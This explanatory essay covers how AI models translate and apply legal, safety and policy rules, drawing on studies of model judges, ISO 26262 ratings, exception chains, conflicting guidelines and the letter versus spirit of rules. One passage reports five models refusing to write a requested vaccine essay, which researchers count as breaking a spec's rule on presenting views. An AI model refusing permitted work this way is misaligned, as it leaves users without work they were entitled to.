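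In the story, a gym manager improvises a clause during sign-up that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer has no chance to change it, and the manager can't prove it was negotiated. In Kimi's tree, a term counts as not negotiated only if the seller both drafted it in advance and can't prove it was negotiated. The manager improvised the clause, so by this tree it isn't unfair. In Claude's and GLM's trees, either condition is enough, so the clause is unfair. Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's version wrong because the burden of proof is a procedural safeguard, not an extra condition.

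GLM's tree gave the right result but shared a different mistake with Kimi's. Both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated". Under the directive, it is only one situation in which a term always counts as not negotiated, and there can be others. Comparing the two trees can't reveal this mistake because they agree on it. Vernie and Grabmair found it by reading the trees. If all nine models had made the same mistake, the solver would not have detected it.

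### Measuring disagreement with entropy

Similar problems arise when developers use written principles to train a model or judge its behavior. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. They then used five open-weight models to judge whether each response in real chatbot conversations complied with a given rule.

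He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers "yes", the entropy in bits is:

> *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0. With five judges, a 4–1 vote gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 vote gives 0.97. An even split, like the 4–4 split over the AI Act, gives 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Entropy measures how divided a panel is but not which side is right, so a 4–1 vote gives 0.72 bits even when the majority is wrong.

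For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel failed to agree in more than half the conversations. The panel split in over 85% of conversations on the two most divisive rules. One of these required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

Unexpectedly, the disagreement over the equality rule was between models and didn't depend much on the method of interpretation. In another test, a single model applied all the rules using 12 different methods of interpretation, and its answers on the equality rule hardly changed. The highest entropy for that rule was 0.029, the lowest maximum of any rule.

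This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a bread recipe, one judge may fail the response because it doesn't recognize a right to equality, while another passes it because the rule seems irrelevant. He and colleagues observe that training methods of this kind don't check whether a rule applies to a situation. In a building code, the scope of a clause determines where it applies. Clause 7.2 is about escape doors, so nobody has to decide whether a window complies with it.

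### Prescribing a method of interpretation

Courts limit disagreement partly by using established principles of interpretation. He et al. turned 12 of these principles into instructions. "Narrow" means staying close to the wording, "Broad" means giving more weight to the purpose, and the other ten come from more specific legal principles. Under "Negative Implication", for example, the mention of one thing is a reason to exclude others.

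The researchers gave the panel each instruction in turn and tested the five most divisive rules on 5,000 conversations. Average entropy was highest, or nearly highest, when the judges had no instruction. Prescribing a method therefore tends to reduce disagreement, but the effect depends on the rule. Most methods reduced disagreement about a rule to "minimize assumptions about the user". For a rule that the model should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 methods removed more disagreement than it added in conversations on which the judges had previously agreed.

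Restricting the permitted methods can increase entropy, although He and colleagues state that it can't, since fewer methods remain. Suppose 10 of 12 methods lead to "yes" and two lead to "no", which gives an entropy of 0.65. If an authority permits only four methods, two leading to each answer, entropy rises to 1. Prescribing a single method would remove this source of disagreement, but the judges could still apply that method differently.

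Someone still has to choose which method to prescribe. A building authority can legitimately tell its checkers to read exceptions narrowly. But if a software company adds the same instruction to a prompt, it changes the results for every borderline building, and the architects may never know.

### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues also tried to make the rules themselves clearer. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one used all 12 methods to judge sample conversations under each wording. One version kept the wording with the lowest entropy and repeated the process. The other used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for low entropy and for staying close to the original text.

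Entropy fell sharply for all five rules they rewrote. The rules in this table are shortened:

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
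| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 methods gave a different answer from the rest in every conversation, the average would be 0.41, which is about where the rule on overall threats started. After the rewrite, its average fell to the level expected if one method differed in about one conversation out of 12.

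However, the first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A bread recipe neither opposes nor promotes slavery, so it clearly passes the new rule. Entropy may have fallen largely because almost every ordinary conversation now complies.

A majority of seven human reviewers found no substantial change of meaning in the chosen rewrites. He et al. acknowledge a subtle shift in the rule on torture, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings. In a building code, the same kind of shift could matter a great deal. "The landlord shall keep the escape route clear" requires the landlord to remove a bicycle a tenant left on the stairs. "The landlord shall not block the escape route" is easier to apply consistently, but doesn't require the landlord to remove the bicycle.

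The same model that judged the candidate wordings also judged the final test, using the same 12 methods. The test conversations were new, so the improvement isn't limited to the examples used in the rewriting. But the experiment doesn't show whether the panel of five models, or a group of people, would also agree more often.

### Is agreement evidence of a correct translation?

If two translations of a standard give different results for the same case, either at least one translation is wrong or the standard leaves the case open. Either way, an expert should review the case.

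Agreement is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of nine models has a 20% chance of misreading a clause. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 2%. If they all make the same errors, the chance is still 20%, and using nine models is no better than using one. Real models fall somewhere in between. They learn from much of the same text, and in Vernie and Grabmair's study they also had the same prompt and lacked the same recitals.

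Agreement is worth even less when a system has selected for it. A rule that every response complies with would have zero entropy and be useless. He et al. acknowledge that their rewriting process doesn't guarantee that a rule keeps its author's intent. They penalized large edits, but a small edit, such as deleting "not", can reverse a rule.

Models can agree and still be wrong. If nine models all classified the flat's front door onto a shared staircase as "within" a dwelling, they would be consistent but wrong, because clause 7.2 leaves that question open. Consistency is still valuable, because people in the same situation should get the same answer. But a test of correctness needs cases whose answers someone with authority has already decided, including cases where the right answer is "not settled".

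### Judging risk under ISO 26262

Some standards neither remove judgment nor leave it entirely free. They divide it into narrow questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, does this when engineers assess what could happen if a part malfunctions. They judge three things:

- **Severity (S0 to S3):** how badly people could be hurt.
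- **Exposure (E0 to E4):** how likely the vehicle is to be in the situation where the malfunction is dangerous.
- **Controllability (C0 to C3):** how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. C3 is the hardest to control.

A table then gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The result can also be QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality processes are enough. If none of the classes is 0, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

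In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a car that is slowing down as it approaches an intersection at 40 km/h when it produces unwanted drive force. A vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, is crossing 33 m ahead. Experts rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which totals 8 and gives ASIL B. A model's ratings matched the experts' except for controllability, which it rated C3, bringing the total to 10 and the level to ASIL D.

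At a steady 40 km/h, a car covers 33 m in about three seconds. The model apparently based its answer mainly on the severity of a collision and did not account for the time available to brake. This error would cause unnecessary work, because ASIL D has the strictest requirements. The opposite error is more dangerous. If someone chooses C1 when the right class is C3, a system that needs the safeguards for ASIL D gets only those for ASIL B.

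SAFARI contains 3,000 such cases from real automotive projects, all about unwanted drive force. Nine models assessed the 1,000 test cases, with three similar solved cases in each prompt. Each model did this once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once without, giving 18 sets of results. Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison. For example, it assigned C2 if there was no driver or if another road user was within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise.

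The scores below are macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Judgment | Best model | Simple program | Sets of model results the program beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

An ordinary program looked up the ASIL from the three classes and always did so correctly, so all the errors in the final level came from the judgments. The highest plain accuracy any model reached for the ASIL was 53.3%.

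Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Across the nine models, the share of cases wrongly rated QM when they needed ASIL A, B or C rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the dataset, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. The model with 53.3% accuracy used step-by-step reasoning. QM is the most common level in the data, so a model can improve its accuracy by choosing QM more often while missing more hazards.

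Engineers agree on these judgments much more often. The two specialists who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That figure may be somewhat high because they had trained together on difficult examples and were reviewing existing assessments. It covers written descriptions as well as risk classes, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' accuracy. Still, it suggests that "controllable" has a fairly stable meaning among trained engineers, and that the models haven't learned it from three examples.

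The models' low scores may also partly reflect missing information. In one of the published examples, the experts describe the car as going downhill, which would make it harder to stop, and Wu and colleagues count the model's failure to mention this as an error. But the scenario printed beside the experts' description doesn't mention a slope. If the model was given only that text, it had no information about the hill.

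## Exceptions, precedence and conflicting clauses

A clear clause can still give the wrong result if another clause limits it. Exceptions often have exceptions of their own. The dwelling exception in clause 7.2 is simple, but suppose the invented building code also restores the width requirement in lodging houses. An escape door within a dwelling is then exempt from the minimum clear width unless the building is a lodging house.

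Let A mean that the door is wide enough, B that it is within a dwelling and C that the building is a lodging house. The door complies if this formula is true:

> A or (B and not C)

A wide door always complies. For a narrow door, there are four cases:

| Within a dwelling (B) | Lodging house (C) | Result for a narrow door |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fails |
| No | Yes | Fails, since there is no exemption to cancel |
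| Yes | No | Passes, because it is exempt |
| Yes | Yes | Fails, because C cancels the exemption |

A translator could also read the lodging house as a second exemption, which gives "A or B or C". In a lodging house, every narrow door fails under the first formula and passes under the second. The two formulas agree on all other buildings, so tests on offices and family homes would not reveal the mistake.

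### Rules that defeat other rules

Each new exception changes the formula, and a long formula soon stops resembling the clauses it came from. Defeasible logic keeps each clause as a separate rule and adds a ranking that determines which rule wins when two of them conflict. The version for legal rules marks each conclusion as an obligation [O], a permission [P] or a prohibition [F]. The lodging house example might look like this:

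```
r1: escapeDoor                            => [O] wide
r2: escapeDoor, inDwelling                => [P] not wide
r3: escapeDoor, inDwelling, lodgingHouse  => [O] wide
Ranking: r2 beats r1, r3 beats r2
```

To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule whose conditions are met. It must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. For a bedroom door in a family home, r1 and r2 both apply, and the door may be narrow because r2 is stronger. In a lodging house, r3 also applies and defeats r2, so the door must be wide. If the building code later exempts historic lodging houses, a programmer can add one rule and one line of ranking without changing the rest.

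Without that ranking, r1 and r2 block each other in the family home, so the program can prove neither the obligation nor the permission.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had language models translate 22 short passages on handling complaints from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into defeasible deontic logic. They compared the results with 52 hand-written reference rules. A version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 44 other passages from the code gave one of the best results. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them matched a reference rule in both conditions and conclusion. The text supported some of the unmatched rules. One required a supplier to explain how it prioritizes complaints if a customer asks for urgent treatment, which the reference rules had left out.

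The models also had trouble connecting clauses. One passage lets a supplier close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for that compliance but didn't use it when they translated the other clauses. Nothing could make the condition true, so a supplier could never close a complaint without the customer's consent.

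Horner and colleagues left out the ranking of rules because their data rarely called for one, but the passage on closing complaints seems to need it. A complete translation has a general rule against closing a complaint and a separate rule that permits it with consent. When a customer consents, both rules apply, and the program can't establish the permission unless it specifies which rule is stronger. The experiment shows that models could write many of the individual rules, but it doesn't test whether they can work out which rule takes precedence.

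### Higher, later or more specific

Lawyers have three traditional tie-breakers for conflicting rules. A higher rule overrides a lower one, so a statute overrides a local regulation. A later rule overrides an earlier one of the same rank, and a specific rule overrides a general one. None of these is needed when both rules can be followed. If one clause requires a door to be at least 850 mm wide and another requires at least 1,050 mm, a 1,050 mm door satisfies both.

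Tie-breakers matter when complying with one rule means breaking the other, and they can give different answers. Suppose a 2025 building code requires every escape door to open from the inside without a key, while a 2018 standard for secure psychiatric wards requires escape doors to stay locked, with keys for the staff. The building code is later, but the ward standard is more specific. Lawyers would usually keep the ward standard unless there were signs that the new code's drafters meant to replace it. If the building code is a statute and the ward standard is only a regulation, the building code normally takes precedence because it ranks higher, unless the statute allows regulators to make exceptions.

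If a program ranks later rules above earlier ones and specific rules above general ones, its ranking becomes circular when a later general rule conflicts with an earlier specific one. Someone has to decide which tie-breaker takes priority, and that is a legal decision even if a programmer makes it.

Sometimes no tie-breaker applies. A rule about historic buildings and a rule about doors that serve more than 60 people can both cover the same door, but neither is more specific than the other. If two committees of equal standing published them in the same year, rank and date don't help either. A faithful translation would then report a conflict instead of choosing one rule.

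### The Aethis study of exception chains

Even when the text makes the ranking clear, a model may not follow it. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* with 225 cases about UK citizenship requirements, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy. All three researchers work for Aethis, which sells the rule engine that performed best in their study.

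The spacecraft law requires a crew member to have at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. If A means meeting the basic requirement, B being 60 or over, C an orbital mission and D having 1,000 hours, a person qualifies on this point if:

> A or (B and not C) or D

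In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. It wrongly rejected an unlicensed 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, who qualifies through the exemption for experienced pilots. Simpson and colleagues think that most models treated this exemption as if it depended on age. That reading would be "A or (B and (not C or D))", where A is having a license, B is the age exemption, C is an orbital mission, and D is the experience exemption, which here only restores the age exemption. This misreading doesn't explain every error. Opus also rejected a licensed 60-year-old with 999 hours who was going on an orbital mission. This person had lost the age exemption but didn't need it, because the license met the basic requirement.

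The researchers ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. If the trials were independent and had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 4.2%. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers would therefore not have helped. (Another table in the paper shows one correct answer in three attempts at a failed case, which doesn't quite fit with this result.)

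They then tried a corrective prompt, instructing the model to consider each exemption independently and warning it about exception chains. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly approved 20 people, including one with 499 flight hours and others with expired medical certificates. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 made one error, up from none. This was the only corrective prompt they tested systematically, so a better one may exist.

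By April, most of the original failures had disappeared. Under the same model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 cases right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models had changed without notice, which would be a serious problem for anyone who approves a system based on a test. A difference in the test setup is also possible, because they had corrected one earlier result after finding a fault in their testing code and withdrawn another that they couldn't reproduce.

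Models still made some errors on harder insurance cases in April. Opus 4.7 got 18 of 20 new cases right, and GPT-5.4 got 19 or 20, depending on its reasoning setting. Three of the four model configurations approved the same invalid claim, in which the project was large enough for extra cover but the claim had already failed an earlier condition. No construction insurance specialist had checked the expected answers.

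The Aethis engine got every case right, but the formal rules it ran also served as the answer key. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine executes its rules correctly, not that the rules match the law. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. A model helped write the rules, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case, and the engine got 94.8% right. The paper's case-by-case comparison implies that Opus 4.7 got 92.6% and Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8% when they answered directly.

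Much of the engine's advantage came from three tasks that the researchers chose because the rules had several parts. The researchers had also seen the test cases for these tasks while refining the rules. On one of the tasks, about a loan contract clause, Sonnet alone got 16 of 27 cases right and the engine got all 27. On the six tasks chosen at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. An engine probably helps with rules that have many parts, but it helps newer models less than the March results suggest.

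### Policies with dependent rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests exceptions in much longer policies. In each of its 1,000 cases, a model must list every policy rule that a chatbot broke in a conversation with a user. Each conversation has three policies. The simplest has only independent rules. The next adds exceptions, which can waive other rules, and conditional rules, which can make them stricter. The hardest has the same structure but replaces familiar ideas with invented ones.

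In one case, a chatbot explains how to use a named person's social media posts without saying that this isn't legal advice, which would normally break a basic rule. But the user's editor is pressing them to meet a deadline, which triggers an exception. The exception waives the basic rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't do this, so the right answer lists the exception as violated and leaves out the basic rule.

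The table shows how often two of the strongest models in the study listed exactly the right set of broken rules, excluding the cases they refused to answer:

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| Same structure, invented concepts | 33.0 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

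The policies get longer between the first two rows, so the drop in scores doesn't by itself show that exceptions are hard. A model that judged each of 16.1 rules independently with 96.2% accuracy would score 54.0%, as GPT-5.5 did. With the same accuracy on 28.7 rules, it would score about 33%, which is close to GPT-5.5's actual 35.3%. Opus scored below the 38% that the same calculation predicts for it. Both models scored far below their predictions on the invented concepts.

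The breakdown of errors is better evidence. Exceptions make up only 19% of the rules in the second kind of policy, but they were the largest source of errors for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though other details ruled the exception out. Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake in the spacecraft cases, where it rejected people who were exempt.

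Some of the errors may be in the answer key. Models wrote the policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers just over 90% of the time. If 2% of the individual labels were wrong, a perfect reader would exactly match only about 56% of the answers for the second kind of policy.

GPT-5.5's score on policies with exceptions rose from 35.3% to 51.5% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already gathered. This suggests that a long standard given to a model should put each requirement next to its exceptions. More reasoning also helped, mostly on the harder policies. On a smaller set of cases, Opus 4.7's score on policies with exceptions rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it worked inside Claude Code, which lets it work through a task in steps. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so current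 scores may be considerably higher.

### Conflicts among twelve guidelines

The rules in SafePyramid come from one policy with a set order of priority, but clinical guidelines often come from separate medical societies, and nobody has decided whose advice takes precedence. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) looked for conflicts among 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease.

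In their system, DeepSeek-V3.1 turns each recommendation into a rule with a condition *C*, which describes a group of patients, and an action *A*, such as recommending or prohibiting a drug. The solver Z3 then compares pairs of rules. Two rules have a "local conflict" if:

*C*₁ and *C*₂ can both be true of the same patient, neither condition implies the other, and *A*₁ allows a drug that *A*₂ prohibits.

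To find out whether *C*₁ implies *C*₂, the solver checks whether any patient could meet *C*₁ but not *C*₂. If one condition implies the other, Xie and Du call the pair an "implication conflict". If the conditions are equivalent, the conflict is "intrinsic". The definitions of local and implication conflicts also leave out pairs in which a specific rule has priority, but they don't define when a rule has priority.

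Two rules can conflict without either being more specific. For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is between 30 and 45. Another prohibits the drug for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. Someone with diabetes, kidney disease, an eGFR of 38 and dizziness from low blood pressure falls under both rules, but each rule also covers many patients the other doesn't.

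After an expert corrected the rules, the solver found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic ones. Local conflicts are therefore 94% of the total, although the paper gives 90.6%. In one of the intrinsic conflicts, one guideline advises continuing the drug in patients on dialysis and another advises stopping it.

These numbers probably overstate how often the guidelines would leave a doctor unsure what to do, because doctors normally treat a strong reason not to give a drug as overriding a general recommendation to give it. The case of the patient with low blood pressure may be easy to decide, even though neither guideline states which rule takes precedence. A doctor can also follow both rules in the study's example of an implication conflict, where one advises avoiding metformin, another diabetes drug, when the eGFR is below 45, and the other prohibits it below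 30.

Some guidelines conflict because one is older than the other. Older guidelines often excluded patients with an eGFR below 30, while newer ones lowered the limit to 20 or 25 or dropped it for some uses. The "later rule" tie-breaker is reasonable here because the newer limits reflect newer evidence. It doesn't resolve the conflict over the patient with low blood pressure, which would remain even if both guidelines had appeared on the same day.

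Without human correction, the system found 90% of the conflicts in a test set of 226 pairs, and 83% of the conflicts it reported were real (F1 score 0.861). GPT-5 found only 19% of the conflicts (F1 score 0.298). The comparison favors the system because the test pairs came from its own output, which experts had then corrected. If the system had missed a recommendation entirely, any conflict involving that recommendation would be missing from the test. This bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

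The translation into rules was less accurate than the conflict score suggests. The expert judged 80.1% of 565 rules fully correct. More than half of the errors came from missing context, such as a heading that limited a recommendation to people with type 2 diabetes. Without that limit, a rule applies to too many patients and can appear to conflict with rules meant for other patients.

### Two answers in the US tax code

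Conflicts can also occur within a single section of a law. Section 121 of the US tax code lets home sellers exclude some of their profit from taxable income. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple if both spouses meet certain conditions, including having lived in the home for two years. People who sell early for reasons such as a new job get part of the limit, in proportion to the time they have completed. The law applies this reduction to the single or joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which one applies when only one spouse has completed two years.

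*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines a case that the legal scholar Lawsky had identified. A man has owned and lived in a house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell the house a year later because her job has moved. He has completed the required two years, but she has completed only one.

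If each spouse has a separate limit, the couple can exclude $250,000 plus half of $250,000, or $375,000. If the reduction applies to the joint limit, the answer depends on how their periods are combined:

| Months counted for the couple | Reduced joint limit |
|---|---|
| Shorter period (12) | $250,000 |
| Average (18) | $375,000 |
| Longer period (24, the full requirement) | $500,000 |

The study's main comparison uses the shorter period, so its two answers are $375,000 and $250,000. If one spouse has completed the two years and the other has completed *m* months, the gap between these readings is:

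> $250,000 × (1 − *m*/24)

The gap is $125,000 at 12 months and disappears at 24.

GPT-4o found the inconsistency with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable" and pointed to a possible problem. Adding a Prolog version of the law to the prompts didn't change this. Yadamsuren and colleagues then ran the Prolog code directly. Their first version contained only the reading with separate limits, so it had no second reading to compare it with. GPT-5 helped them find this gap by checking the code against Lawsky's, and the revised program calculated both answers and reported when they differed.

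The program could map the inconsistency precisely only because people already knew about both readings. Comparing versions written by several models, as Vernie and Grabmair did, is a better way to find a reading nobody has suspected.

In Catala, a programming language for tax law, the programmer instead writes a general rule and its exceptions and must state which has priority before the program runs. This prevents the program from giving two answers, but it can hide that the law left the choice open. Here, a regulation from the US tax authority has settled the conflict in favor of separate limits. A current translation should therefore give $375,000 and cite the regulation, since the priority doesn't come from section 121 itself.

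### Contradictions in AI developers' specifications

AI developers face the same problem when they write rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricts dangerous information. If a user asks for information that could be used for research or harm, a model may break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

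In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by having models write more than 300,000 requests in which two values from a list of 3,307 conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" save 50%, with no caveats.

Twelve models answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favors it), and then scored the answers. The measure of disagreement was the larger of the two values' standard deviations. Unlike the entropy that He and colleagues used, this measure accounts for how far apart the answers are.

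Three models then judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. The judges faulted all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where the five models disagreed strongly. The specification may be to blame, because five very different answers cover many of the possible responses. If all of them break a rule, there may be no answer that follows every rule.

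Strong disagreement between models doesn't prove that the text contradicts itself, because a difficult request can make models disagree and make mistakes even if the rules are consistent. The 9.7% also includes answers that the judges considered ambiguous, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the cases were real contradictions when they read them.

The judges often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fault an answer, the figure for strong disagreement would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. The Model Spec's rules on accuracy didn't settle whether an omission counts as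 inaccurate.

Looking only at disagreements between models would also miss some conflicts between rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec's instruction to present views from across the range of opinion. But the refusals fit its rules on factual accuracy, so the models agreed even though the rules conflicted.

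## When the wording and the purpose of a rule diverge

A rule's wording can conflict with its purpose. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* mentions parking in a space for disabled drivers without a permit, which is illegal whatever the driver's state of health. Someone who can barely walk but left the permit at home breaks the rule, even though the space exists for people in that condition. An officer deciding whether to write a ticket has to choose between the rule's wording and its purpose.

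Anyone who applies clause 7.2 must choose between its wording and its purpose when an 840 mm door would let everyone out in time. Legal philosophers usually discuss this choice using a hypothetical rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### No vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart introduced the park rule in a 1958 article, "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals". He argued that the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A judge can apply the rule to a car just by knowing the language, but has to decide whether the rule ought to cover roller skates, often by considering its aim.

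Hart's best argument is that general rules couldn't guide anyone without a settled core. Most visitors to the park have to interpret the sign at the gate without a judge, and it works only because they agree on what it means in most cases. If drivers first had to work out the reason for the ban, the owner of a quiet electric car might decide that it was about noise and drive in. Hart wanted to separate what the law is from what it should be, and he didn't claim that the settled meaning always gives a good result.

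Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the ban applies to it. Fuller argued that a car seems like an easy case only because any sensible purpose for the ban would cover it. Readers rely on a rule's purpose all the time, but they notice this only when the purpose conflicts with the wording.

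Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger is guilty under the law's wording, although the legislators almost certainly meant to stop people like the other man.

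Fuller's argument poses a problem for anyone who automates a standard. Hart's account suggests a division of labor in which a program decides the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to a person, as ARCHER does with its MANUAL_CHECK label. But the program would never refer the memorial truck to a person, because the truck is clearly a "vehicle". A search for vague terms would not find the problem either.

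Frederick Schauer accepted that a rule's wording can give the wrong result even in clear cases, but in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) he defended following it at least most of the time. If officials may set a rule aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose, they are applying the purpose, and the rule makes no difference. This matters because some officials are hurried, biased or mistaken, and following the text prevents the errors they would make by relying on their own judgment. It also keeps the power to make exceptions with the park authority instead of each guard.

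Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 doors, and the wording of the code gives the wrong result for 20 of them. Inspectors who may depart from the wording correct 15 of those errors, but they also misjudge 5% of the other 980 doors, which adds 49 new ones. The total rises from 20 to 54. If they misjudge only 1% of the other doors, the total falls to about 15. In general, allowing departures reduces the number of errors if

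> *m* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *w*

where *m* is the share of cases in which the wording misfires, *c* is the share of those that the decision-maker corrects, and *w* is the share of all other cases that the decision-maker gets wrong by departing from the text. The formula counts every error equally, although approving a door that traps people is far worse than rejecting a harmless one. Still, it shows that the case for following the text depends partly on how well a particular decision-maker judges purposes, which researchers can test.

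### Harmless cases caught and harmful cases missed

Schauer calls a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't threaten its purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Most rules are both. The station law is over-inclusive because it covers the tired passenger and under-inclusive because it leaves out the man with the blanket.

Clause 7.2 has both faults too. If we roughly assume that 1.3 people per second pass through each meter of clear width, 60 people need about 54 seconds to get through an 850 mm door and about 55 seconds through an 840 mm door. The narrower door fails the clause over a difference of less than a second. With a 61st person, the minimum width jumps to 1,050 mm, although that person would add less than a second at 850 mm.

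Conversely, a door can pass the check and still stop people from leaving quickly. Clause 7.2 covers only width and the direction of opening, so a 900 mm door passes even if its handle jams in hot weather or it leads to a corridor full of a tenant's boxes.

The authority is also more likely to hear about over-inclusion than under-inclusion, because a designer whose 840 mm door was rejected has a reason to complain. Nobody appeals against a pass, so an authority that judges its checker by the number of complaints may never learn about the jammed handle.

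A more detailed rule can reduce both kinds of error. The authority could replace the two widths in Table 3 with a formula for escape time and add a test for handles. But each addition makes the rule harder to apply, and the drafters still can't foresee everything. The exceptions in most standards are similar additions, made after someone noticed that a rule covered too much.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

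Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The experiment tested the assumption that a speed limit leaves little room for wording and purpose to diverge, because a program only has to compare two numbers. Their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, was presented at Stanford in April 2013 and later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) identifies the programmers as third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy.

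Each student had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. They all used the same data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, and the same list of speed limits for the route. Each student worked alone but belonged to one of three groups, which had different instructions. The first group had to implement "the letter of the law" and the second its intent. The third received a detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, and a spoken briefing on it.

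Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets the programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest could issue more than 500 tickets for an hour of ordinary driving. The specification made the programs more alike, but they still didn't fully agree.

A hypothetical drive shows how careful programmers can differ so much. A sensor records a car's speed once a second. The car travels 3 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, slows to the limit for two seconds, then goes 3 mph over for another 20 seconds.

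| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading over the limit | 50 |
| Every unbroken stretch over the limit | 2 |
| Any speeding during the trip | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 5 mph over the limit | 0 |

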